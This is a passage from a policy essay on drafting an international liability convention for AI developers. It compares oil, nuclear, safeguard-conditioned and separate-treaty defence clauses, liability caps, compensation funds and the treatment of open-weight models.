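| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
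| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The last column adds the cost of the programme to the company's expected loss, which cannot exceed its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. If the advanced programme were enough to excuse the company from liability, choosing it would cost $50 million in total, and the company would do so.

Such a rule would also encourage the comprehensive programme, as Ramakrishnan suggests, but not enough for the company to adopt it. If the court excused only companies with the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $190 million more than on the basic one to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. It would therefore stay with the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would spare the public $1.8 billion of expected damage. A safeguard condition helps when companies cannot pay in full,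 but it does not replace compulsory insurance or direct regulation. Ramakrishnan also concludes that AI needs regulation before harm occurs.

### Open-weight models

Liability for misuse would probably lead developers to publish fewer models. Ramakrishnan points out that open release has public benefits for which the developer is not paid, such as letting outside researchers study a model's internal workings. Open release can also help people who defend computer systems. If a published model helps attackers once and defenders a hundred times, a developer under strict liability must pay for the harm from the attack without being paid for the help to defenders.

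Weil would use subsidies to reward public benefits like these. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change a developer's decision about a particular capability. A developer that receives a large research grant still saves money by removing a feature that criminals might use. Only a subsidy for that feature would change that decision, and governments are unlikely to design thousands of such subsidies.

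Ramakrishnan is probably right about subsidies, but the effect on most open-weight models need not be large. Under a $1 billion cap, a model with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster of at least that size has an expected liability of $10,000. A small developer's main difficulty would be finding an insurer that accepts that estimate. A model with a 1 percent chance has an expected liability of $10 million, but discouraging the release of such a model may be the purpose of the convention.

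The Paris Convention offers a way to help small developers. A state may set a lower liability limit, down to 70 million euros, for a nuclear installation that it considers unlikely to cause significant damage. The OECD explains that if the damage turns out to be greater, the state must pay the difference up to the normal limit. An AI convention could treat less dangerous models in the same way, so that victims would not lose compensation if a state underestimated a model's danger. But a government that wanted to help its own AI industry could be too quick to call a model safe, leaving its taxpayers to pay the difference.

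### Would states refuse to join?

Tran expects rivalry between states to make it hard to agree on a binding liability regime. An American delegation might also insist on broad defences, since the White House has proposed shielding developers from liability for users' crimes. If the United States did not join, claimants would have trouble reaching the assets of American developers. Weil would like countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's court judgments, but acknowledges this may not be feasible.

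Adding defences does not guarantee ratification. No state ratified the Lugano Convention, despite its defence for careful operators. The Paris Convention is in force without a terrorism defence, and the major powers accepted a space treaty without a war defence. States had many other reasons for these decisions, so the record is weak evidence either way. Still, it suggests that negotiators should not accept a defence that removes victims' claims merely because they assume other governments will demand it.

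Lower limits for a few years might persuade some hesitant states to join, but an AI convention should count those years from the day a state joins. The 2004 revision of the Paris Convention let some new members set their operators' liability at 350 million euros instead of 700 million. The OECD notes that this concession lasted five years from the revision's adoption in February 2004. The revision came into force only in January 2022, nearly thirteen years after the concession had expired.

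### Four ways to draft the clause

Drafters have four main models to choose from. The table assumes that the convention has no compensation fund unless the chosen model includes one.

| Drafting choice | Who pays if a criminal misuses a carefully protected model | Who pays after an act of war | What the court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the oil-type clause | the developer, unless the defence succeeds | nobody | whether the criminal "wholly" caused the damage |
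| Copy the nuclear-type clause | the developer | nobody | whether the damage was "directly due to" war |
| Condition the defence on safeguards, with a war clause | nobody | nobody | whether the safeguards were appropriate |
| Write a separate instrument for attacks | the developer, then a fund | the same, if the instrument covers the act | whether the event was an attack or an accident |

**Copying the oil-type clause** would give negotiators familiar wording and protect a developer whose model played only a trivial part in a crime. But nobody could predict how courts would apply "wholly" when a criminal had bypassed a safeguard, so insurers would find the risk hard to price. This uncertainty is tolerable in the oil system because a fund pays the victims when the defence succeeds. If an AI convention copied the clause without the fund, victims would lose that protection.

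**Copying the nuclear-type clause** would give victims of crime and terrorism the clearest claim. It may also encourage honest testing. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. Under a nuclear-type clause, such evidence would matter much less because the developer would be liable anyway.

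The clause's disadvantage is that careful and careless developers would owe the same amount after the same attack. With a low cap, neither would have enough reason to spend on prevention, as the $8 million example shows. Trials would also reveal less about how a developer had behaved, and Ramakrishnan counts such disclosure as a benefit of fault-based lawsuits. The clause would therefore work best with a high cap and safety rules that a regulator enforces.

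**Making the defence depend on the developer's safeguards** would reward precautions even if the liability cap was low. It would also be the fairest option for a developer that had done everything it reasonably could. But victims of the most skilful attackers would receive nothing, and every large claim would require a trial about the developer's security. Internal warnings would also become more damaging to the developer, so some companies might avoid looking for problems. If drafters want to reward precautions, lowering the cap for careful developers seems better than excusing them completely.

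**Writing a separate treaty for attacks** would let drafters set compensation to suit that risk. They could combine a capped payment from the developer with a larger fund, and leave ordinary accidents to another treaty. States that could not agree about terrorism could still join the treaty on accidents. The risk is that too few states would join the one on attacks, as happened with the 2009 aviation treaties, where the treaty on attacks has too few members to start its fund.

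AI would also make the boundary between the two treaties harder to apply. People can usually tell a hijacking from an engine failure, but investigators may never learn whether an AI agent malfunctioned or followed a hidden instruction. Victims should not have to wait for that answer, so both treaties could require the developer to make the same initial payment. Only the funds would then have to dispute the cause.

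The drafters would also have to define an attack. They could follow the aviation treaty's method and borrow offences from the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, which covers the release of poisons and biological agents. But that convention does not apply to the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict. If the drafters borrowed its scope unchanged, they would reintroduce a war exclusion, even if the AI convention had no war clause.

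If states will not finance a fund, the nuclear-type clause with a high cap is the best of the four choices for private attacks, because it leaves victims a solvent defendant to sue and requires the shortest trials. If states will finance a fund, a separate instrument could pay victims more. Without a fund, neither the oil-type clause nor a full defence for careful developers is acceptable, since each could leave victims uncompensated after the kind of disaster that a convention should cover.

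War damage needs a different solution, because a company should not owe compensation when an army bombs its data centre, but its customers and their patients should not go uncompensated either. The best compromise is probably a narrow war clause that excuses only damage directly due to the fighting and requires states to pay for that damage instead. If states refuse, drafters should consider leaving the clause out and relying on the liability cap to protect developers.
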